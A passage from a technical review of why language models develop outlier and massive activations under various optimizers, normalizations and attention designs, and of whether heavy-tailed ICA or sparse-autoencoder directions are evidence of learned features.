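| Model | Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | None | 314 | 78 | 31.9 |
| | Softmax-1 | 106 | 81 | 31.6 |
| | OrthoAdam | 261 | 11 | 32.4 |
| | Both | 7.6 | 7.0 | 31.8 |
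| Llama 2 design, 130M | None | 435 | 170 | 17.4 |
| | Softmax-1 | 208 | 181 | 17.2 |
| | OrthoAdam | 436 | 170 | 17.4 |
| | Both | 4.2 | 6.9 | 17.3 |

The GPT-2 results seem to separate two causes. Softmax-1 removes much of the tail at the first token, where massive activations occur, but does not change it at other tokens. OrthoAdam does roughly the opposite. A GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters showed the same pattern, and Kaul and colleagues concluded that the two phenomena are unrelated.

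The Llama results don't fit that conclusion. OrthoAdam alone changed nothing in Llama, even at tokens after the first, but when combined with softmax-1 it removed nearly all of the remaining tail. If the outliers at those later tokens had nothing to do with softmax, OrthoAdam should have reduced them with either softmax function. Even in GPT-2, the first token's kurtosis falls below 100 only with both changes. The optimizer and the softmax therefore interact, more strongly in Llama than in GPT-2.

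With both changes, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a kurtosis of 3.1 at the first token and 3.0 elsewhere, compared with 1,657 and 352 in the standard model. Its perplexity was 13.3, and the standard model's was 13.4.

The first token's massive activation has mostly disappeared in the new model. Kurtosis could also fall to near 3 if the strong direction still existed but no longer lay along an axis, but the first token's activations are too small for that. Its largest value averaged about 56,800 in the standard model. Spreading that over 2,048 coordinates at random would leave a largest entry of roughly 4,500, but Kaul and colleagues measured 182 in the new model. The whole stream might also have shrunk, since normalization makes its overall scale irrelevant, but that alone would not explain why the first token's largest value fell from eight times that of the other tokens to 1.4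 times.

### Per-channel gains are a second source

Kaul and colleagues also varied the optimizer, the normalization and the softmax in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. The SGD runs had eight times as many steps as the others.

| Optimizer | Gains in the normalization | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Per-channel (LayerNorm) | Ordinary | 264 | 26.9 |
| Adam | Per-channel (LayerNorm) | Softmax-1 | 245 | 26.5 |
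| Adam | Per-channel (RMSNorm) | Softmax-1 | 230 | 26.6 |
| Adam | Single | Softmax-1 | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Single | Softmax-1 | 71 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Single | Softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD | Single | Softmax-1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Ordinary | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | Per-channel (RMSNorm) | Softmax-1 | 381 | 26.7 |
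| OrthoAdam | Per-channel (LayerNorm) | Softmax-1 | 188 | 26.6 |

The SGD rows extend the earlier comparison to a model about ten times larger. SGD with momentum also reached a lower perplexity than Adam, so poor training does not explain the lack of outliers. RMSProp is essentially Adam without the running average of the gradient. It halved the kurtosis but left it far above 3, so scaling each weight's update separately produces outliers even without momentum.

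In the rows with different gains, changing from per-channel gains to a single gain lowered the kurtosis from 230 to 140 under Adam, which is still very high, and from 381 to 3 under OrthoAdam. This is compatible with the finding of Elhage and colleagues that replacing LayerNorm made no difference, if Adam's scaling and the per-channel gains can each single out native axes. Elhage and colleagues would then have removed one source while the other was still active, so the outliers remained. Restoring the per-channel gains brings the heavy tails back even when the optimizer works in other axes, because each gain scales one coordinate of the stream whichever optimizer trains it.

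The row with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax is harder to explain. Attention reads the stream through weight matrices, so the choice of softmax cannot favour a native axis. If *Q* rotated each block of weights completely at random, every orientation of the stream would be equally likely, and the kurtosis should be near 3 with either softmax function. It was 323, so something other than the gains must still have distinguished the axes, perhaps the simpler structure of the actual rotations, or rounding. Ordinary softmax may then cause a direction to grow very large, while these weaker asymmetries make it grow along an axis. Kaul and colleagues don't test this. The table also seems to rest on single training runs, so the difference between 188 and 381 may mean little.

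In the model trained with Adam, the coordinates with unusually large MLP output weights also had unusually small running averages of the squared gradient. Adam divides each update by the square root of that average, so these weights take steps that are large compared with their gradients. In the model with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the averages were much more even across coordinates.

An outlier could cause small gradients as well as result from them. When one coordinate dominates a vector, making it larger hardly changes the vector after normalization, so the weights that write to that coordinate receive small gradients. SGD would almost stop changing these weights, but Adam would rescale the gradients and keep taking steps of ordinary size. This loop requires both Adam and normalization, and would help explain why the two together produce such extreme values.

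### Similar tokens allow heavy tails

He and colleagues compared Adam with two rotated optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP. Shampoo tracks which rows and which columns of a weight matrix tend to have large gradients together, and derives its axes from these correlations. SOAP runs Adam in those axes and then rotates the step back, much like OrthoAdam with a learned *Q*.

In a test on a model with 125 million parameters, training with SOAP produced fewer outliers than training with AdamW. Kurtosis, defined here to equal 1 when all coordinates are equally large, was 61 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP. The SOAP model also had lower perplexity at full precision, 14.8 compared with 15.4. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity to 59 for the AdamW model but only to 16.4 for the SOAP model.

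The architecture mattered as much as the optimizer. A transformer block designed by He and colleagues omits the usual normalization layers. It multiplies each layer's contribution to the residual stream by a small number and normalizes only the queries and keys, because training became unstable without some control on attention. After 6 billion tokens of training with AdamW, the standard 7-billion-parameter model had an average kurtosis above 600, while the new one stayed below 10 with about the same loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, both designs reached a perplexity of 13.9. Adam alone therefore produces only modest outliers in this architecture.

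The identity that He and colleagues derived helps to explain why. If all token vectors have the same length, it implies an upper limit on their kurtosis:

kurtosis ≤ *d* × (average squared cosine similarity between tokens)

For *d* = 768, a similarity of 0.1 between all pairs of tokens limits the kurtosis to about 8, while a similarity of 0.8 allows up to about 490. If tokens are nearly perpendicular, no optimizer can create a large steady outlier. The architecture thus affects the maximum kurtosis, and the optimizer affects how close the kurtosis gets to it.

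Their measurements follow this pattern. In a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the worst outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000 and an average similarity between tokens above 0.8, and both peaked at about the same point in training. Scaling down each layer's contribution to the residual stream reduced both the similarity and the outliers. Extreme outliers rarely occurred in the last layers, perhaps because the model can't easily predict different words from nearly identical vectors.

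Removing normalization from a trained model provides evidence for the same conclusion. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes GPT-2 models fine-tuned to divide each vector by a constant instead of by its own size. After this change, the first token's vector was no longer unusually long, and the attention sinks were much weaker. Rotation cannot change a vector's length, so the drop in length is evidence that the strong direction itself had shrunk.

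### Muon is not enough by itself

Muon, a newer optimizer, avoids most of the extra computation that OrthoAdam and SOAP need. It takes the running average of a weight matrix's gradients, factors it as *UΣVᵀ*, where *U* and *V* have perpendicular columns and *Σ* is diagonal, and uses *UVᵀ* as the step. Rotating the gradient by *R* turns *U* into *RU*, so the step becomes *RUVᵀ*, the original step rotated by *R*. Muon therefore has no preferred axes, which is a reason to expect it to prevent outliers.

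Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, using 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Like most users of Muon, they normally kept Adam for the token embeddings. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 at full precision.

| Optimizer | Other changes | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
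|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | None | 1,819 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | None | 1,575 | 11.4 |
| Muon for everything | None | 361 | 11.7 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Single gain | 67 | 11.2 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Embedding projection | 703 | 12.3 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Both | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Muon made little difference while Adam still trained the embeddings and the model still had per-channel gains. The embedding projection places one learned matrix between the embeddings and the residual stream and another before the output, so that the axes in which Adam updates the embeddings are separate from the stream's native axes. The kurtosis fell to zero only when Park and colleagues addressed both the embeddings and the gains. This agrees well with Kaul and colleagues' results, which came from a different optimizer and architecture.

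The experiment does not isolate Muon's contribution, because Park and colleagues did not train a model with Adam and both architectural changes. They also cite He and colleagues as evidence that normalization without learned parameters prevents outliers, but He and colleagues found that it does not prevent them under Adam.

Outliers in a model trained with Muon are weak evidence against the optimizer view, because AdamW may still train some of the model's parameters. In *MUON+* (2026), for example, AdamW trains the embeddings, the output matrix, the normalization layers and the position encodings.

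Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full recipe on a trillion tokens, and the excess kurtosis stayed near zero throughout. When rounded to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Training took about 2% longer.

The new model still had attention sinks, although it had no massive activations by a test that looks for values more than six standard deviations from the mean. In the model trained with Adam, the queries and keys of sink heads had a few huge coordinates, and most tokens got strongly negative scores. In the new model, the large values were spread over many coordinates, and the scores were more balanced. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so either arrangement can produce a sink.

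However, kurtosis across coordinates and the six-deviation test both depend on the axes, so they would miss a strong first-token direction spread evenly across the residual stream's coordinates. Comparing the length of the first token's vector with the lengths of the others would show whether such a direction remains.

Muon has a weaker effect in fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam. The Muon models had lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks, and they lost less accuracy on six of eight when rounded to 4 bits. On one of those six, they had slightly higher kurtosis than the Adam models. Fine-tuning starts from weights that may already produce outliers, so a small and uneven effect is not surprising.

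### Letting attention heads switch off

Gated attention tests the role of softmax without changing the optimizer. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used AdamW to train models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for any one token, on 400 billion tokens. They varied where the gate acts in the attention calculation and what it depends on.

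| Gate | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| On each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| The same, but never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.90 |
| The same, but independent of the input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| On the values | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 |

A gate that could approach zero removed most of the massive activations and nearly all of the attention sink. The same gate with a minimum of 0.5 removed little of either, although it added the same number of parameters. This is good evidence that massive activations grow because attention heads need a way to output nothing. Every model was trained with Adam, so Adam's per-coordinate updates are not enough to produce massive activations when heads have another way to switch off.

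The gate on the values greatly reduced massive activations but left 30% of attention on the first token. Park and colleagues also found attention sinks without massive activations.

The best gate removed outliers and also improved the model. Some of the gain may come from the nonlinear step that a gate adds, but extra parameters are not the main reason. A gate with a single number per head added only 1.6 million parameters, yet it gave a better perplexity (5.79) than adding 400 million MLP parameters (5.96). Gates also made training more stable. In one comparison of 48-layer models at a high learning rate, the standard model diverged while the gated one trained normally.

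The gate experiments measured the largest activation rather than kurtosis, so they provide little evidence about outlier coordinates on ordinary tokens. Softmax-1 left those outliers in place in the GPT-2 models, and Qwen3-Next still has one despite its gates. Changes to attention seem to reduce mainly massive activations, and removing the outliers on ordinary tokens requires changing the optimizer, the normalization or both.

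### Residual connections preserve the tails

The residual connection, which adds each layer's output to the existing stream, is another part of the recipe that keeps outliers going. The formula for mixtures of independent features shows how. Suppose the coordinates of a vector are independent, with equal variance and an excess kurtosis of κ. If a layer replaces each coordinate with an equal mixture of all *d* of them, the excess kurtosis becomes

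κ × *d* × (1/√*d*)⁴ = κ/*d*

With random Gaussian weights it is about 3κ/*d*, which is of the same order. In a network with 1,000 coordinates, one such layer would reduce an excess kurtosis of 300 to less than 1.

A residual connection carries each coordinate forward without mixing it with the others. If a layer adds independent Gaussian values that make up a tenth of the new variance, an excess kurtosis of 300 falls only to 300 × 0.9², or 243. After twelve such layers, it is still about 24.

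Experiments published in 2026 are consistent with this calculation. Activations stayed nearly Gaussian in all layers throughout training in transformers without residual connections, but became less Gaussian in transformers with them, which also lost much more accuracy under simple low-precision rounding. However, the models without residual connections started from orthogonal weight matrices and were trained with optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, so the experiments don't show that removing the connections would be enough to keep activations nearly Gaussian under Adam.

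Residual connections also force all layers to use the same coordinates, whereas each layer could otherwise use a differently rotated basis. Large outliers seem to depend on these shared coordinates. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) found that outlier coordinates appear early in training and are especially common in activations connected to the residual stream.

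### Prevention and removal

Setting outliers to zero can ruin a trained model whose weights depend on them. Models trained without outliers learn weights that don't depend on them, and they perform about as well as standard models.

Methods that prevent massive activations often work by giving the model another way to perform the same function. Softmax-1 and gates let attention heads output nothing without relying on a massive activation. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but returned to ordinary softmax, the outliers came back and perplexity rose slightly. These results suggest that the large values have a function but aren't necessary for it.

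The recipe of Park and colleagues is a better test because it keeps ordinary softmax and adds no gates. Its performance shows that the rescaling Qiu and colleagues attribute to outlier coordinates does not require huge values on individual coordinates. The rescaling may still require a strong direction, since one spread over many coordinates could do the same job and the measurements by Park and colleagues could miss it.

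Some methods of preventing heavy tails interfere with training. An early method, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off the ends, so that a weight can be exactly zero. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) reports that models that predict the next token could not be trained successfully with the original version, and proposes a revised version with which they can. In He and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, raising Adam's ε a thousandfold reduced the kurtosis to below 10 but slowed learning considerably.

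Prevention is also relevant to the claim behind *S2D* (selective spectral decay) that the strongest directions are meaningful but their extreme magnitudes are artifacts. The claim about magnitudes now has good support if "artifact" means that the magnitude depends on the training recipe, of which the optimizer is only one part. The largest first-token activation differed by a factor of about 300 among the 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 models, at almost the same perplexity.

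The prevention experiments do not test the first half. Kaul and colleagues suggest that outlier coordinates represent nothing meaningful, because the same ones are large on every text, but coordinate 275 in the modded-nanogpt model is a counterexample. A direct test would be to train a model with OrthoAdam and look for the direction that best reproduces word frequencies. If that direction exists but is spread over many coordinates, the optimizer determined its alignment with a single coordinate and perhaps its size, while the model learned its content from the text.

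## Whether high kurtosis is evidence of a feature

ICA components can't be a by-product of Adam's preference for the native axes, because ICA would find the same components if the activations were expressed in any other axes. They could still be a by-product of the text, of ICA's search or of a few extreme tokens, in which case an untrained network would yield them too. An untrained network probably would yield directions that detect single words. The case that a direction is a learned feature is stronger if the direction depends on a wider context.

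### Rotating the activations only rotates the components

Suppose we multiply every activation vector *x* by an orthogonal matrix *R* and run FastICA again. The mean is also multiplied by *R*, so centring works as before. The covariance matrix Σ becomes *R*Σ*Rᵀ* and its inverse square root becomes *R*Σ^(−1/2)*Rᵀ*, so each whitened vector *z* becomes *Rz*. If the search starts from *Rw* instead of *w*, every token keeps its old projection, since (*Rw*)ᵀ(*Rz*) = *wᵀz*. FastICA's update is a weighted sum of the token vectors and the current direction, and the weights depend only on these projections, so each new direction is *R* times the corresponding direction in the original run. Every component is therefore multiplied by *R* but keeps the same value on each token, and so has the same kurtosis.

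FastICA starts from random directions, so two runs can end at different components even on identical data. A fair check would be to rotate the starting directions as well, or to compare the rotated run with one where only the random seed changes.

Some common preprocessing steps preserve this property and others break it. Dividing each token's vector by its length preserves it, because rotation doesn't change length. So does keeping only the directions of highest variance, or dropping the first token of every text. Clipping, rounding or deleting individual coordinates breaks it. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance is harmless if full whitening immediately follows, since whitening undoes any invertible linear change, but not if the vectors are length-normalized in between. Liu and Han use only steps that preserve the property. For the last layer of GPT-2 Small, they take the residual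 stream before the final LayerNorm, so the LayerNorm's per-channel gains don't affect the fit.

The dictionary an SAE learns is only partly independent of the choice of axes. Rotating the activations and the SAE's weights together leaves its reconstruction error and sparsity unchanged, so the best possible dictionary rotates with the activations. But researchers usually train SAEs with Adam, whose updates depend on the axes, so an SAE retrained on rotated activations may learn a dictionary that is not just a rotated copy of the original.

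The argument applies to a model and a rotated copy of itself, not to two models trained with different optimizers, which may have learned different things. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) showed such a difference in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They trained a small image network with either SGD or Muon on the same pictures of handwritten digits, each with an added bright pixel whose position also gave away the digit. On test pictures where the pixel contradicted the handwriting, the SGD network more often gave the handwritten digit, while the Muon network more often gave the digit indicated by the pixel.

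Changing a feature's strength can greatly change its kurtosis. If a feature is on for 1% of tokens, doubling its strength from 5 to 10 times the standard deviation of the surrounding noise raises its excess kurtosis from just under 4 to about 24. An optimizer could therefore move a feature up or down a kurtosis ranking without adding or removing the feature.

Dragutinović and colleagues measured what their networks relied on, but did not fit ICA or SAEs. A direct test for language models would be to fit ICA to two of the models that Kaul and colleagues trained, one with Adam and one with OrthoAdam, and match the components by their values on the same text. If most components matched, the optimizer would mainly have changed the directions that represent the features.

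### Most directions look Gaussian whatever the data

A heavy tail is informative only if most directions don't have one. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) explains that the data vectors must be nearly equal in length and nearly perpendicular to one another, but may otherwise have any structure.

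The projection of one fixed vector onto a random direction is approximately Gaussian, with a spread proportional to the vector's length. If the vectors in a dataset are nearly perpendicular to each other, their projections onto the same random direction are nearly independent, and if they also have equal lengths, the projections look like a sample from a single Gaussian. These conditions are geometric and don't involve features, so projections onto a random direction can look Gaussian in a trained network, an untrained one or a set of photographs.

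Duembgen (2024), in *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings*, notes that when vectors differ in length, typical projections look like a mixture of Gaussians of different widths. Such a mixture has heavy tails. If half the tokens have vectors three times as long as the rest, a typical direction has a kurtosis of 4.9 instead of 3, regardless of what the direction represents. Liu and Han avoid this problem by scaling all vectors to the same length before measuring kurtosis.

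Their random baseline may still be too easy to beat. They drew 32,768 random directions per layer without whitening the activations. A random direction in unwhitened data mostly reflects the few directions with the most variance, whereas ICA searches a whitened space in which all directions have equal variance. Random directions drawn after whitening would be a fairer comparison and might have somewhat heavier tails.

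### How a search finds structure in noise

ICA searches for the least Gaussian directions, so the relevant question is how extreme the best direction would be if the data contained only noise. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, answered this for *n* samples of Gaussian noise in *p* dimensions as both numbers grow:

- If *p*/*n* goes to infinity, some projection can approximate any distribution at all.
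- If *p*/*n* approaches a fixed positive number, some distributions become impossible, but various non-Gaussian ones remain.
- If *p*/*n* goes to zero, all projections look Gaussian.

They warn that projection searches, including ICA, can therefore find apparent structure with no statistical significance when samples are scarce.

*Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) shows that if *n* is even and *n* samples of noise have at least *n* − 1 dimensions, some direction puts half the samples at one point and half at another. The measured excess kurtosis on that direction is −2, the lowest possible value, although the true value is zero. A search for heavy tails fails in the opposite way, by finding a direction with a spike, where one sample is far from all the others. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) describes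 such spikes in artificial signals and in recordings of brain activity.

A spike from a single token can produce very high kurtosis. After whitening in *p* dimensions, a typical token's vector has a length of about √*p*. Along the direction that points straight at one such token, its projection is also about √*p*, so that token alone adds about *p*²/*n* to the kurtosis, where *n* is the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, pure noise therefore contains directions with an excess kurtosis of almost 590, about twice that of the "After" component. Log-cosh is also sensitive to these spikes, since its average along such a direction is about 0.13, far below the Gaussian value of 0.37. So many of Liu and Han's fits to only 1,000 vectors may have converged because spikes are easy to find.

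One million activations in 2,000 dimensions are much safer, because *p*/*n* is only 0.002, close to the case where all projections look Gaussian. But that result is about the overall shape of the distribution, which one token in a million hardly affects. Kurtosis can depend heavily on a single token, and the relevant number for it is *p*²/*n*, which is still 4. A similar term, with extra logarithmic factors, appears in Grozavescu and Girolami's error bound for ordinary kurtosis.

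An excess kurtosis of 30 or 300 is thus well beyond what independent noise would produce at this sample size, but a value of 1 or 2 is not. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, a single typical token could add about 5.3 to the excess kurtosis. The component for a polynomial or quadratic expression has an excess kurtosis of only 2.6, so its kurtosis alone is no evidence that it is real. But Liu and Han found it with log-cosh, which a single token hardly affects in a sample this large, so it is more credible than it would be from its kurtosis alone.

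#### Tokens from one document are not independent

These estimates treat the million tokens as independent, which they aren't. Liu and Han drew them from a public collection of 10,000 documents, or about 100 tokens per document, and tokens from the same document share a topic, an author and often a format. Suppose the activations have 2,000 dimensions, the 100 tokens from one document share a fifth of their variance, and everything else is noise. Along the direction of the shared part, all 100 tokens lie about 20 standard deviations from the mean, and the excess kurtosis is about 15. The genre and topic components in the sample had excess kurtosis between 4 and 46, so a single unusual document could produce a tail as heavy as many of theirs.

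For a feature that varies by document, the effective sample size is closer to 10,000 than to a million. With 2,000 dimensions, *p*/*n* is then 0.2, in the range where noise has non-Gaussian projections. Särelä and Vigário found a related problem in signals dominated by slow changes, where ICA returned broad bumps instead of spikes. They argue that the strict ICA model cannot solve this problem.

The gaming component responded to newly written sentences as its label predicts, as did nearly all the others that the second expert tested. This is the best evidence against overfitting, because a direction fitted to one accidental document probably would not respond this way. Overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain most of these components.

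#### A search can also miss what is there

Too little data can also hide real directions. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) studied data that are Gaussian in every direction except one. The number of samples needed to find that direction grows in proportion to the number of dimensions *d* if computing power is unlimited, and as *d*² for computationally efficient methods. *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (Auddy and Yuan, 2023) had established the *d*² limit up to a logarithmic factor. Ricci and colleagues proved that FastICA needs about *d*⁴ samples when started at random.

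For 2,000 dimensions, *d*² is 4 million and *d*⁴ is 16 trillion. These are growth rates rather than exact requirements, and real data can need far fewer samples. FastICA found non-Gaussian structure in small patches of photographs with 2*d*² samples, but not with 2*d*. Ricci and colleagues attribute this to the strong non-Gaussianity of real images. Language model activations may be similar, since Liu and Han got readable components from one million vectors. But these results suggest that FastICA mainly finds the most strongly non-Gaussian features and may miss others, so failing to find a component is poor evidence that a model lacks the feature.

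### One token in a million

Real activations contain tokens far more extreme than any in Gaussian noise. If one token out of *n* lies *A* standard deviations from the rest, and the rest are Gaussian, the kurtosis is about

(3 + *A*⁴/*n*) / (1 + *A*²/*n*)²

The table applies this to a million tokens. The last column gives the number of tokens on which a noiseless on/off feature would need to be active to have the same excess kurtosis.

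| Distance of the one extreme token, in standard deviations | Excess kurtosis | Active tokens for an on/off feature with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 | 179,000 |
| 50 | 6.2 | 90,000 |
| 100 | 98 | 9,700 |
| 200 | 1,479 | 670 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 4 |

A simple way to check whether a single outlier token caused the high kurtosis is to delete the ten most extreme tokens and measure again. The excess kurtosis barely changes for a feature active on 9,700 tokens, but it drops from 98 to about zero if one token at 100 standard deviations was responsible.

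To test whether an attention sink causes a direction's heavy tail, one has to exclude all the sink positions and see whether the tail remains. Deleting ten tokens is not enough, because a sample of a million tokens contains about a thousand first tokens if texts are about 1,000 tokens long. Repeating the measurement on new text doesn't help either, because a tail caused by a sink will be just as strong there.

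Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers, but on clean data it can need fewer samples than standard contrast functions such as log-cosh. In Ricci and colleagues' model, SGD with a smoothed objective reached the *d*² limit with kurtosis but needed about *d*³ samples with the standard functions.

### Untrained networks

A heavy tail may come from the text itself, even if it recurs on new text. In an untrained transformer, each vocabulary item has its own random embedding. If the model has 2,000 dimensions and a word makes up 0.1% of the text, then along the direction of that word's embedding, the other words are distributed roughly like Gaussian noise and the word lies about 45 of their standard deviations from their mean. The excess kurtosis is therefore about 440. A search for heavy tails would easily find this direction, and an annotator could correctly label it with the word.

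Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the corresponding test with SAEs. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by Gaussian noise, with the mean and variance of each original matrix;
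- the same, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix kept;
- the model's own starting weights, before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word had a different vector each time.

A language model wrote a description of each sampled SAE feature from text that activated it. The same model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers. The control stayed near chance, which shows that the scores depend on words having consistent vectors, and a random network provides these without learning.

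Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different vocabulary items. In the trained model, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models, the spread was lower and did not increase with depth, and most SAE features detected only one or a few tokens.

This weakens the evidence for narrow ICA components much more than for broad ones. Liu and Han's annotators attributed 65 of their 150 components to single words or to spelling and form. An untrained model would probably yield many similar components with equally heavy tails, but few that depend on context, as the gaming component does. The directions with the heaviest tails tend to need the least context, so an untrained network could produce similar ones most easily.

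Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained and random one-layer transformers apart by their interpretability scores, and that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The first result is consistent with Heap and colleagues' own finding that randomized versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably lower. To explain the chess result, they suggest that useful concepts such as a knight fork need not be rare in the way that words are, so the input contains less sparse structure for a random network to pass on.

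Random layers may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small untrained MLP and trained SAEs on the output. These SAEs did almost as well as SAEs trained on the MLP's output when its input was built from sparse features. If this carries over to transformers, heavy tails could appear even where the input had none. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect matters more than the structure already present in text.

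Training increases kurtosis in some networks. Ricci and colleagues measured the excess kurtosis of first-layer filter responses to photographs throughout the training of three image networks. It was near zero early on and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, as the filters turned into edge detectors. ICA, applied directly to the photographs, produced similar filters, while PCA did not. The photographs had heavy-tailed directions before training began, and the networks learned to use them. So a heavy tail that comes from the data can still indicate something a network has learned, but showing this requires comparing the network before and after training.

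#### Random parts in a trained SAE

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized parts of the SAE and left the trained language model unchanged. One baseline fixed the dictionary directions at random values, and another did the same for the weights that determine which tokens activate a feature. A third let each dictionary direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random start stayed at 0.8 or more. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for sparse probing, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

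The third baseline leaves room for real learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a real feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The two baselines with fully fixed parts are therefore better evidence that good scores don't require a meaningful dictionary.

### Features with light tails

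An on/off feature that is active on 21% of tokens has almost no excess kurtosis, and its average log-cosh is also close to a Gaussian's (0.367 compared with 0.375). Its distribution is clearly lopsided, but FastICA's usual contrast functions don't measure this because they treat positive and negative values alike. Ricci and colleagues confirmed that FastICA did not find a hidden variable that was lopsided but had no excess kurtosis.

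ICA can find the light-tailed features that are active about half the time, because it searches for departures from the Gaussian in either direction. ROTATE would miss them because it maximizes kurtosis, and so would a researcher who examines only the components with the highest kurtosis.

A graded feature can be even harder to detect by kurtosis. If a model represents its own uncertainty or the formality of a text on a scale, and the values follow a bell curve, the feature's direction looks like a random one. ICA cannot separate two such features even with unlimited data, because two independent Gaussians of equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation.

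Kurtosis can identify the plane of a circular feature but not a particular axis within it. Suppose a model arranges the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, and 1% of tokens name a day, each equally often. Every direction in the plane of that circle then has an excess kurtosis of 147. A search for high-kurtosis directions might therefore return one component that separates Monday from Thursday and another that separates Tuesday from Saturday, and an annotator who labelled them separately would miss that the days form a circle.

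Superposition can give even sparse features low kurtosis. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. If all features are equally frequent and equally strong, a true feature's direction has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.28, compared with 0.14 for a random direction, because the other active features interfere with it. When the features varied in frequency, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them, mostly the most frequent, while explaining 71% of the variance. Language models have far more dimensions, so their features may overlap less, but nobody knows how many features they represent.

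### Controls for a claim of meaning

Before claiming that a heavy-tailed direction represents something, a researcher should measure its kurtosis again on new documents. Holding out random tokens is not enough, because tokens from the same document would fall on both sides of the split. Grozavescu and Girolami caution that held-out data can show that a direction is spurious but can't fix the search that produced it. If the search found only noise, the direction that scores best on new data will still be noise.

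Refitting with another random seed shows whether a component depends on where the search started. Refitting on a second model, trained from different starting weights, is a stricter test. The two models may use different axes, so the comparison should use the components' values on the same text rather than their directions. This test doesn't rule out word detectors or attention sinks, which would appear in both models.

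Word detectors can be tested by comparing the trained model with an untrained one, but the choice of untrained model matters. Heap and colleagues found that models with matched random weights resembled the trained model more closely than the original starting weights did, so a comparison with the starting weights alone may exaggerate the effect of training. A model that keeps the trained embeddings but randomizes the other weights can be used to show what the trained layers add to the embeddings. Annotators should also label directions from the trained and untrained models without knowing which model each direction came from.

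The last control is to change the activation along the direction and see whether the model's predictions change as the label implies. Strengthening the gaming component, for instance, should make words about games more likely, and more so than an equally large change along a random direction. A change in predictions is weak evidence for the label by itself, since setting a massive activation to zero can ruin a model's predictions on every subject. Success on a standard benchmark may also be weak evidence, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to specific facts, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones.

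## Whether a model's own axes carry more meaning than rotated ones

ICA and similar searches don't depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its activations. But anyone who studies individual coordinates needs them to be more meaningful than arbitrary axes, and a few outliers don't establish this. One coordinate could track word frequency while the other 767 mean no more than random mixtures would. In the most direct test so far, published in 2026, native axes still carried slightly more meaning than rotated ones after the most extreme values were set aside.

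### Matching one coordinate at a time

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three were Mamba models, which have a residual stream but replace attention with another mechanism.

1. Run the model on many sentences and record the residual stream after each block, averaged over the tokens of each sentence.
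2. Take a target that also varies from sentence to sentence, such as one coordinate of another model.
3. On some of the sentences, find the single coordinate that correlates most strongly with the target, whether positively or negatively.
4. Measure the correlation of this pair on the remaining sentences, and average over all targets.
5. Repeat the matching after a random rotation of the stream, with ten different rotations.
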